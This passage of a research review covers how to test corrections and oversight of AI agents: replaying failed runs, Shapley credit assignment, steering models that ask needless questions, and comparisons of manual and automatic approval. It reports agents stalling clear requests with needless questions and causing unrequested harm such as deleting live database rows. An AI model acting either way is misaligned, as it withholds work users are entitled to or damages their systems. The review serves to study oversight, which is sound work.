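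Bonagiri and colleagues checked by hand 30 repairs from each of the two web sets. Of the cases they could settle, 20 of 22 were correct on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp. This is somewhat reassuring about the judging model, but it doesn't replace running the agent.

On the programming tasks, rewriting the whole answer repaired about twice as many failures as replacing a step. CausalFlow's edits were smaller, which helps a developer who wants to locate the fault but matters less to someone who only needs a working program. The counts for this set are inconsistent, because 523 successes and 488 failures total 1,011, but there are 947 tasks.

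On the math problems, CausalFlow with repairs did no better than the same model writing out its reasoning. CausalFlow needs the agent to record its work in a fixed format, which lowered its initial accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for the plain method. The 173 repairs raised the total to 1,162 correct answers out of 1,319, the same number the plain method got without repairs.

### One success is enough

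A CausalFlow step gets a score of 1 after a single success, however many versions fail. If each version has a chance q of success for reasons unrelated to the correction, the chance that a harmless step looks responsible is

1 − (1 − q)^K

The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one step in an eight-step run looks responsible, if all the tries are independent. Eight steps was about the average length of a run in a follow-up test on the math problems.

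| Chance of success per try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 3 tries at each of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 71% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 92% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | over 99% |

The math agent ran at a temperature of 0.7 and succeeded three times out of four, so it would probably have succeeded on some of the problems it failed if it had simply tried again without any edit. A better score would subtract the success rate of reruns without edits from the success rate of reruns with them. Bonagiri and colleagues repeated the procedure three times on 12 failed math runs, and it repaired seven, eight and six of them. The total is fairly stable, but luck alone could also produce a stable total.

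The paper's own check of the score is hard to interpret. In this check, precision is the share of steps scored 1 for which at least one new version turns the failure into a success. By the score's definition, precision should always be 100%, but the reported values range from 68% to 84%. This may be because some successes didn't recur when the system checked them again.

The model that writes the new versions receives the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, the share of versions that succeeded fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. The share hardly changed on the math problems and rose by 6 percentage points on the programming tasks. Part of the success on web questions seems to come from hints that a real overseer might not have.

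*AgenTracer* (2025) also substitutes correct actions in failed runs, but does so to train a model that identifies the faulty step. Ma and colleagues suggest that such models could supply DoVer's diagnoses, which would still need to be tested with replays.

### Correcting false claims about proteins

*Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of correcting a scientific agent's false claims. The agent, running on the model Intern-S1-Pro, answered 346 questions about proteins and got 141 wrong. A second agent listed the claims in each failed run and checked them against scientific papers and web pages. A third agent replaced some of the false claims with corrections, and the first agent continued from that point with its earlier context restored.

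If the answer was still wrong, the system corrected different claims, or more claims, until the agent succeeded or the attempts ran out. This repaired 65 of the 141 failures (46.1%).

| Type of failure | Runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link between the evidence and the answer | 68 | 48.5% |
| False fact | 36 | 36.1% |
| Other wrong answers | 6 | 100% |
| Stuck in a loop of tool calls | 29 | 41.4% |
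| No answer | 2 | 50.0% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that false facts are the hardest errors to repair, because later steps build on them. This explanation is plausible, but with so few runs, the gap between 36.1% and 48.5% could be due to chance.

They treat a set of corrected claims as the root cause if the new answer is right, and argue that restoring the context "strictly isolates" the effect of the correction. Restoring the context keeps the earlier steps the same, but the later steps still vary at random and the system stops at the first success, so this test has the same weakness as CausalFlow's score.

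The edits also did more than correct a claim. The instructions for writing them call for a short passage in which the agent admits that its earlier reasoning was unsupported, states the corrected fact and decides to look at all the options again. On a multiple-choice question, deciding to look again could help by itself. The instructions ban labels up to "option 6", which suggests as many as six choices. An agent that dropped its first answer and picked at random from the other five would be right 20% of the time, and at least once in three tries 49% of the time. The agent presumably does better than guess, but the example shows why a placebo edit containing only the decision to look at the options again would be useful.

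### Model-written edits on benchmark tasks

All three studies used edits written by language models. The eight people who steered failed runs in AGDebugger wrote their own edits, but only two reached the right answer, which is too few to estimate an effect. People might write better edits than these models when they know something the agent can't look up, such as which seller they prefer. They might also write worse ones, because a user overseeing a real task rarely has the correct answer.

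The tasks were benchmark questions with known answers or programs with tests, so scoring them was fairly easy. Scoring a report or a purchase is harder, and the user's standard may change while the agent works. The tasks also had few lasting consequences, so the systems could try many edits and keep the ones that worked. A user can't do that after an agent has paid for the wrong museum tickets.

The studies also edited only failed runs. This suits debugging, where the developer already knows the run has failed, but someone watching a live run doesn't know how it will end. The studies didn't measure how often the same edits would spoil a run that was going well, so they can't show whether intervening during live runs would help on balance.

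The missing comparison, rerunning the same steps without an edit, would be easy to add to DoVer because it already saves the state before each step it edits. Three such reruns for each of the 234 trials in its first three sets would take 702 replays, the same number as the edited runs. They would show how often the agents succeed without an edit, for comparison with the 18% to 28% success rate on those sets with one.

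## How is credit divided when several steps or edits act together?

People often correct an agent several times in one run. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions with simulated users, the users sent about seven messages per session on average, and 27 in one of the longest. Some of the real users in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* repeatedly took control and handed it back. When such a run succeeds, the agent may have needed only one of the corrections or several of them.

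Replaying the run with and without each correction doesn't fully determine how to divide credit among them. Two corrections may do the same job, or one may work only if the other is there. Changing an early step also makes the agent choose every later step again, so the test of that step includes the effects of all the steps after it.

### A run as a chain of causes

Causal Agent Replay, the tool Shah published in June 2026, divides credit among the steps of a failed run. It treats the run as a structural causal model, in which each event depends on earlier events and on chance. A scoring rule rates the whole run from 0 to 1.

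The tool can change a step in five ways:

| Operation | In the ticket run |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent chooses a date again, with nothing else changed. |
| Set the action | The agent clicks Saturday, whatever it would have chosen. |
| Replace the result | The calendar comes back with the weekday written beside each date. |
| Change the history | The agent's messages now include the line about Mondays. |
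| Change the model | A different model makes every choice from this step on. |

After any of these changes, the agent is rerun from that point many times, which gives a success rate instead of a single outcome. Human interventions fit the same scheme, since a person who edits a message changes the history and a person who takes over sets the action.

Redrawing the action is the neutral operation and amounts to a no-edit rerun from that step.

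### Why early steps seem to matter

Suppose the agent's search always leads to the museum's site. Redrawing the search still appears to have the same 30-point effect as redrawing the click on the date, because the agent then chooses a date again and picks Saturday in 30% of replays.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) avoids this by keeping a later choice as recorded if everything it depends on is unchanged. For example, if the search comes out the same, the click stays the same. But a language model's history rarely repeats word for word, so the method would probably still redraw most later steps for an agent like this one.

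Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which in this case is the click. He calls this step the point of commitment.

### How stable the answer is

The rule's result depends on the number of replays. Suppose that redrawing the agent's choice at the order summary, where it could still notice the wrong day, rescues 5% of runs. Shah compares each step with the recorded failure and resamples the results at random to put a bootstrap interval around the difference. An ordinary 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero if at least four replays succeed, whether there are 20 replays or 200. On average, one replay in 20 would succeed, or ten in 200, so the interval would usually exclude zero only with the larger number of replays.

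With 20 replays per step, the order summary gets at least four successes only 1.6% of the time and the click 89% of the time, so the rule usually picks the click. With 200 replays per step, the order summary gets at least four successes 99% of the time, so the rule almost always picks it instead. Both answers are defensible, but the rule picks the last chance to save the run, and an earlier step may offer a much better one.

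The answer also depends on how many steps the developer tests. If nothing after the payment can save the run and fixed rules score the replays, no replay from a later step will succeed. But if a language model scores them and wrongly passes one failed purchase in ten, each step after the payment has a 13% chance of reaching at least four successes in 20 replays. With ten such steps, there is a 76% chance that at least one reaches four and the rule picks a step that came too late to matter.

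Shah's paper doesn't describe a correction for testing many steps. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each step. Requiring six successes instead of four would cut the 76% to about 11%, but the click would then pass only 58% of the time.

Correcting for the number of comparisons can change a conclusion. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had 13 models each propose one replacement action for each of 62 failed runs, and compared every pair of models. At least one of the 78 differences was significant before the correction, but none were afterward.

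### Two mistakes behind one failure

The latest-step rule picks one step even when a failure needs two. In the ticket run, the user gets the wrong day only if the agent clicks Sunday and then pays without noticing the day on the order summary. Suppose each mistake recurs 30% of the time when the agent makes that choice again. The run always fails if both mistakes are kept. If the agent makes both choices again, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the total effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

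If the developer redraws one choice and keeps the other mistake, the failure rate drops from 1 to 0.3. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.7, and the two add up to 1.4, which is more than the total effect. This happens because avoiding either mistake is enough to prevent a failure, so the sum counts many of the same prevented failures twice.

Shah's ordinary replays would give different figures again, an effect of 0.91 for the click and 0.70 for the check of the order summary, because redrawing the click also redraws the check.

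The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the gains of cooperation, divides the total without counting anything twice. The calculation starts with both choices redrawn and puts the recorded mistakes back one at a time, in every possible order. Each mistake's share is the average amount it adds to the failure rate across those orders.

| Order | Added by the wrong click | Added by the missed check |
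|---|---|---|
| Click first | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Check first | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The two shares add up to 0.91. Shah tested the tool on an artificial process with these probabilities and an irrelevant third step. The tool estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for the third step, with a total of 0.909. The nearly even split is good evidence that the tool calculates shares correctly. The total is a weaker check, because the contributions add up to the total effect in any order.

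### Two edits tested together

The same arithmetic works for two edits by a person. The test needs four groups of replays: neither edit, only the first, only the second, and both. The success rates below are invented.

In the first pair, the user adds the line "the weeks in this calendar start on Monday" and later tells the agent to check the day on the order summary. In the second pair, the agent starts on a reseller's site. The user tells it to use the museum's own site and then adds the line about Mondays, which is true only of the museum's calendar.

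| Edits in the replay | Monday line, then order check | Museum's site, then Monday line |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| First only | 70% | 40% |
| Second only | 60% | 30% |
| Both | 75% | 75% |

The interaction measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

The interaction for the first pair is 75 − 70 − 60 + 30 = −25 points. The edits overlap, since an agent that has already picked Saturday gains little from checking the day. For the second pair it is 75 − 40 − 30 + 30 = +35 points, because the line about Mondays is useful only once the agent has moved to the museum's site. An interaction of zero would mean that the effects add up. A negative value can also arise when two strong edits fix unrelated errors, because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

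In both pairs, the Shapley shares are 27.5 points for the first edit and 17.5 for the second. Yet dropping the second edit would lower the success rate by 5 points in the first pair and by 45 − 10 = 35 points in the second. A user deciding which edits to keep therefore needs the four success rates, not just the shares.

All four groups must start from the state before the first edit. If the user restarts from just before the order check, the line about Mondays is still in the history, and the test would show that the check adds only 5 points, although it adds 30 by itself. The second edit also needs a rule for when to apply it, such as "when the order summary opens", because the agent may take a different path to that page.

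The rate with neither edit also has to come from replays. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed 536 failed runs by teams of agents, holding the early steps fixed. Even at temperature zero, the same failure recurred in only 81% of replays. In the rest, the agents either succeeded or failed in a different way.

The group with only the second edit can be somewhat artificial, because people choose later corrections in response to what earlier ones did. In a simulated delivery task in *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), removing one user's corrections to a robot changed where and why the other users stepped in, but not how often. Comparing the four groups shows the effect of two fixed edits, but not what the user would have done without the first one.

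### What the tests cost

Interactions take many replays to measure. With 20 replays in each group, the 95% interval for the first pair's interaction would run from about −65 to +15 points, so the user couldn't be sure that the edits overlap. Detecting a 25-point interaction with 80% power takes about 107 replays per group, or 428 in all, compared with 48 for the 40-point effect of the line about Mondays.

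The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that, in a balanced test with four groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of an edit's average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting the average effect, and detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

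The number of groups also doubles with every added edit or step. Exact Shapley values for ten steps need 1,024 groups, each with its own set of replays. To avoid running them all, Shah's tool samples random orders of the steps, and *AgentSHAP* (2025), which divides credit among an agent's tools, also uses sampling. But even 50 random orders of ten steps, with 20 replays at each stage, would take about 10,000 replays. That might be practical for a short run with simulated tools, but hardly for one in which the agent browses real websites.

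### From artificial cases to real failures

Shah's tests used only artificial processes, so the correct shares don't show that the tool can find the causes of a real agent's failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) also object, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, that Shah's paper doesn't report how often replays repeat the recorded actions and doesn't compare restored runs with the original ones.

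Their own experiment shows why that comparison matters. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference. A developer who only compared replays with one another would have missed the fault. However, the final scores were the same throughout, and a fixed program rather than a language model chose the actions, so it is unclear how much such faults would distort a success rate.

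### The cheapest correction that works

Often the user doesn't need to divide the credit. When a wrong purchase requires both a wrong click and a missed check, correcting either is enough, so it makes sense to correct whichever takes less effort. The equal shares of 0.455 can't be used to tell that one correction is enough, because two mistakes would also get equal shares if the user had to correct both.

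Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look for every minimal set of corrections that makes a failed run succeed. Their method tries single corrections first, then pairs, skipping any pair that contains a correction that worked on its own. It also uses a map of the dependencies between messages to narrow the search.

In 90 artificial cases, this method found all the smallest repairs of one or two corrections, using an average of 25 replays. Trying each correction alone and every pair took 56 replays, and calculating exact Shapley values took 3,285. Correcting the two messages with the highest Shapley values always worked, but in two thirds of the cases one of the two corrections was unnecessary.

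The method has a serious limit for a person overseeing one agent, because it considers a pair of mistakes only if they come from different agents working in parallel. It gave no answer in any of 30 further cases where one mistake followed the other, and in a single agent's run, every step follows another. The user would have to test pairs directly, which is still manageable for two or three edits. The user would also have to write each correction, whereas Li and colleagues already had the correct version of every message.

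The easiest correction isn't always at the first mistake or the last. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or entering the right amount could rescue the run. In their tests, when one model could choose which step to correct, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points compared with replaying the agent's original action. The gain was only 28 points when the model had to correct the last step of each run.

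For 5 of the 62 failures, no correction by any of the 13 models worked. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so replacing one action can't fix them, though the models may also have failed to find a single replacement that would have worked.

Shares of credit are more useful to a developer who has to rank many parts of a long set of instructions. In *SkillShapley* (2026), many instructions tied when each was scored by itself or by leaving it out, but Shapley values separated them. Removing the highest-ranked instructions clearly reduced the agent's performance. A developer who reuses the same instructions in thousands of runs may find that ranking worth computing, but a user who wants two tickets for Saturday can stop at the first correction that works.

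## How is an oversight rule or a lasting fix tested across many tasks?

Some changes outlast the run that prompted them. A developer might add the line about Mondays to the agent's permanent instructions, require approval for every payment, give the agent a tool that reads calendars, or retrain the model. Such a change affects every later task, including the many that would have gone well without it.

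### Why replaying old failures is not enough

Suppose a developer collects 50 runs in which the agent bought tickets for the wrong day because the calendar's weeks began on Monday. The developer adds the line "the weeks in calendars start on Monday" to the agent's instructions and replays the runs, and the agent succeeds in 40 of the 50. But many calendars start on Sunday, and none of the 50 runs used one. The table gives invented figures for the next 500 purchases.

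| Calendar | Purchases | Wrong day without the line | Wrong day with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks start on Monday | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Weeks start on Sunday | 300 | 6 | 60 |
| All | 500 | 56 | 70 |

The line repairs 80% of the old failures but still makes the agent worse. Only fresh tasks can reveal this, and they must include kinds of task the agent already did well. The developer should count new errors separately from repaired ones to measure the rule's disruption and recovery rates.

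The developer should randomly choose which new tasks use the new instructions, for the same reason that replays run in shuffled order. The developer should then keep counting how often someone has to step in, since a lasting fix is supposed to save people that work.

ReplayRCA, by Canale and Soulis, includes a live test of an AI supervisor. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor sees the run so far but not how it will end. It can replace only one action per run. It loses credit for letting a mistake through and for stepping in when the agent would have succeeded without it.

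Replaying old failures also doesn't show how people respond to a new rule. In Yan's study, people who set standing rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than people who judged every action (95% interval 8 to 32), and about 15 points fewer than an automatic reviewer. Yan added participants to the rules group after the first random assignment, but the first sample gave a similar result. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

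### Agents that ask needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested lasting fixes for agents that ask too many questions. Their agent receives a list of three items and a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. It must act on one item or ask one question. Each request appears twice in the same words, once with a list that makes the intended item clear and once with a list that leaves it open. When the item was clear, four of the five models asked a question 82% to 93% of the time, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked about a third of the time.

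A fixed rule, rather than a person, supervised these agents. The rule was given the right item, and it flagged each needless question and supplied the correct action. The "human interventions" in the title therefore imitate what a supervisor would do.

To check the rule's verdicts, an independent annotator judged 60 episodes and agreed with the rule at 0.90 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In another 60 episodes, drawn from before and after one of the fixes and shuffled, the annotator found that the fix reduced the need for intervention by 81%, compared with 87% according to the rule. The annotator had mistyped three verdicts, and agreement was 0.79 before they were corrected.

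This is good evidence that the rule judges these episodes as a careful person would. But the annotators had time to look at every episode. People overseeing live agents miss many errors, so a log of their interventions would have gaps that this one doesn't.

### Locating the decision to ask

A model processes text in a stack of layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Zavattari and colleagues used the labeled episodes to calculate a weighted combination of those numbers that separates moments before a question from moments before an action. They then changed only that combination, just before the reply began, in episodes they had not used in the calculation. This turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Changing a random combination never affected more than 1 episode in 74.

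The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The high figures come from a strong change, which pushed the activity beyond its usual level for acting, but the researchers tried random combinations only with a milder change. At that milder strength, the real combination removed 12% to 20% of the questions in four models and 75% in Phi-4, which is still clearly more than chance.

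In the four models that asked the most questions, the activity also showed that the model had recognized the request as clear. When the researchers strengthened that signal in two of these models, they still asked almost as many questions. Training these models to recognize clear requests would probably have targeted an ability they already had.

These results cover a narrow set of models. The team considered 13 model families but found eight unsuitable because they always asked, never asked or couldn't follow the reply format.

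### Changing the model's activity while it runs

Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity during a run without changing the model itself. Zavattari and colleagues steered a small Qwen model only when its activity showed both that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask a question. They tested this rule on three sets of 200 new requests, half of them clear. A simulated overseer with limited attention watched some of the episodes and intervened when the rule called for it.

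| Count per 200 requests, in each of three sets | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions by the simulated overseer | 67, 65, 72 | 9, 0, 2 |
| All failures, including unwatched ones | 91, 86, 95 | 24, 17, 16 |
| Actions taken on unclear requests | 8, 6, 5 | 11, 8, 9 |

The last row shows the side effect of steering: in each set, the agent made two to four more guesses when it should have asked. The study scores a wrong guess and a needless question equally, although shipping the wrong draft is usually worse than asking an unnecessary question. By a rough count, steering removed about 25 needless questions for every extra guess, so it would stop being worthwhile if a guess were more than about 25 times as bad as a needless question.

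Adding an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, the obvious and easier fix, increased interventions from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82.

A small software change was enough to fix another fault, without retraining the model. Three models often asked a question, received the answer and asked again. Once the surrounding software included the agent's earlier question in its context, this stopped completely in the two models that the researchers retested.

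### Why the title says "sometimes"

Steering needs extra software whenever the model runs, so the researchers also tried to build the correction into the model by training it on the rule's corrections. One version changed only the layers where they had located the decision, and the other changed all layers. An edit passed if it did all of the following on fresh requests:

- at least halved the number of interventions
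- at least halved the overseer's total burden
- cost no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions
- lowered the score on a 50-item test of general ability by no more than 5 points

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 tests | Passed 0 of 3, lost too many useful questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Passed 0 of 1, never asked again | Passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3, lost too many useful questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
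| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3, lost most useful questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

The targeted edit worked reliably in only one model, which is why the subtitle puts "(Sometimes)" before "Editing". Training all layers passed 9 of 13 tests, and the targeted edit passed 4. The team twice wrote down a rule for predicting which models would suit the targeted edit, but both rules failed on new models, so a developer would have to test each model.

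The gemma result shows why useful questions need to be counted separately. The edited model handled all 100 clear requests without asking a question, but it also acted on all 100 unclear ones without asking. Training all layers of Qwen had a side effect. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, the model repeated questions the user had already answered.

The overseer's burden is also a less obvious measure than it seems. The study defines it as

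burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

In one test of Phi-4, the simulated overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, a burden of 81/200 = 0.405. The targeted edit cut total failures from 28 to 10 but lowered the burden by only 28%, because most of the burden was watching and the overseer was slow to regain trust. The burden can also make a fix look better than it is, since a failure that nobody watches adds nothing to it. A test of a lasting fix therefore needs to count both later interventions and all failures, including those nobody watched.

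The test should also include the unchanged agent. With OLMo-3, a fault in the test program garbled the model's replies, which made the original model look worse than it was and every edit look better. The team found the fault by checking whether the original model behaved as it had in earlier runs.

### A stop rule that the data overturned

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, studied 347 tasks that one agent system carried out over eight days. A program called Governor watched for patterns that seemed to precede failure. One of its seven rules was meant to end any run that reached 12 steps, on the assumption that long runs were stuck. Deng switched the rule off after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all runs, and that failed runs were shorter on average (7.1 steps against 8.8).

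The figure is observational and doesn't show that extra steps help, because only runs that avoid early failure reach step 15. It still supports a stronger argument against stopping than most such comparisons do. Stopping a run leaves the task unfinished, so the only unknown is how the run would have ended if it had continued, and these runs were allowed to finish.

That argument works only if the rule ended runs, but Deng also writes that Governor only adds warnings to the agent's context and never blocks anything. If the rule advised the agent to finish, nobody knows how the same runs would have gone with and without the advice. The figure also can't show whether asking a person at step 12 would have been useful.

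The evidence for the rules that Deng kept has a similar weakness. Tasks succeeded 96.4% of the time when a rule fired and 86.8% when none did. But the most common rule fires after 12 exploratory steps in a row, so a run that fails at step 4 can never trigger it. Medical statisticians call this immortal time bias, because patients have to survive long enough to receive a treatment, which makes the treatment seem to prolong life.

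Comparing all tasks before and after Governor's introduction avoids that bias. Success rose from 88.1% of 101 tasks to 94.3% of 246, and Newcombe's method gives an interval of about 0 to 14 points for the increase. Deng acknowledges that the tasks or the user's habits may also have changed. The reported average lengths, 22.2 steps before and 14.0 after, are inconsistent with an overall average of 8.7.

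A small change would have made this a proper test. Whenever a rule's condition was met, the program could have sent the warning in a random half of cases and only recorded the event in the other half. Both groups would then have contained runs that had lasted equally long and shown the same pattern.

### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

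The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested. But Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups could differ in several ways.

| Possible difference | Mode it would flatter |
|---|---|
| People keep manual approval for work on live systems, as Anthropic itself advises, and serious harm is more likely there | Auto mode |
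| The safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode | Auto mode |
| Broad permission rules let commands through in "manual" sessions without anyone seeing them | Auto mode |
| Auto mode sessions run longer, with more chances for something to go wrong | Manual approval |
| The rating model treats a click on "allow" as a request | Manual approval |
| People who try a new mode early are more experienced, or more careless | Either |

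The third row could matter a great deal because about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost anything. Auto mode does not apply the broadest ones. Part of the comparison may therefore be between automatic review and no review, which makes it a poor test of human judgment, although it fairly describes how people use the product.

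Looking only at flagged sessions could produce the entire gap. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. These totals are invented, but Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.

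Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code). It doesn't say whether these users submitted fewer pull requests before they switched. Productive developers may be the first to adopt a mode that lets agents run for longer, and an agent can also split the same work into more requests. The direct comparison with 1,053 testers avoids self-selection, but it doesn't measure harm or output in real work.

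### People alone, AI alone and both together

A comparison of two approval modes can't show whether the person improves on what the agent would do alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and both together. On average, the combination beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Without the results for AI alone, the average combination would have looked like a success.

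One set of experiments in that analysis used the same interface, and an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across the whole analysis, people working with the AI did better than people alone when people were stronger at the task, with an average gain of 0.46, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, with an average loss of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

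Most of those systems only recommended an answer, and a person made the final decision in over 95% of cases. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI.

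Few replications have used agents. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 developers coding tasks, chosen because AI models almost always failed them. Developers alone solved 18.9%, the AI alone 0.7%, and the two together 31.1%. This looks like the synergy that the larger analyses didn't find, but because of how the tasks were chosen, it shows only that a person can supply what an agent lacks, not how often agents lack it. CowPilot's much smaller test also compared all three conditions.

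### A trial of manual and automatic approval

A randomized trial could settle what Anthropic's comparison leaves open. It would need at least four groups: developers without an agent, the agent without review, the agent with manual approval, and the agent with auto mode. A fifth could combine auto mode with a person who reviews the plan. Every group would work on copies of real projects because the unreviewed agent might do damage.

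Each task needs its own copy of the code, the database and the accounts. If two tasks share a database, a deletion in one can make the other fail, and the trial would count a single error twice or attribute it to the wrong oversight mode. The agent's memory should be cleared between tasks for the same reason.

People are harder to reset when they switch between modes. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed more careful right after a visible failure, and a developer would carry that caution, or a habit of clicking "allow", from one mode to the other. It is better to assign each developer to one mode throughout. If some switch anyway, the groups should still be compared as assigned, because leaving out those who switch would reintroduce self-selection.

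Serious harm is too rare to be the trial's only outcome measure. To detect a difference between 6.3% and 2.4%, the rates among flagged sessions, with 80% power, the trial would need about 430 tasks per group. If the rates across all tasks were a hundred times lower, it would need about 45,000 per group.

Planted errors make the trial feasible. At fixed points, a program replaces the agent's next action with one that goes slightly beyond the request, such as deleting a shared folder when the user asked to clear a private one. An equal number of harmless actions that look similar would show how often each mode blocks legitimate work. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 65% takes about 170 planted errors per group if they are independent. Several errors judged by the same person are not. With four per developer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number grows by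 a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

That makes 272 planted errors, or 68 developers per group. Four errors spread over several days would also be less likely to make developers suspicious than four in one afternoon.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a new analysis of the 2024 data, found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. Telling developers nothing about the errors they missed could therefore make manual approval look worse than it would be in practice, but announcing each planted error would make them unusually alert. A reasonable compromise is to let ordinary consequences appear, such as a failing test or a missing file, without revealing which errors were planted.

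Graders who don't know which oversight mode was used should score the final state of every task, not just the flagged ones. They should record completed work, unrequested harm, harmless actions that were blocked and the total time the person spent. The number of changes still in use a month later measures output better than the number of pull requests. Repeating the planted errors after several weeks would show whether the person's attention had faded.

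Anthropic could run a simpler version on real work. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. If a random half of accounts received the new default a month before the rest, the difference in harm per account would measure the default's effect, whichever mode people then chose. The safety systems would have to check a random sample of sessions from both halves, or the flagging could still distort the result.
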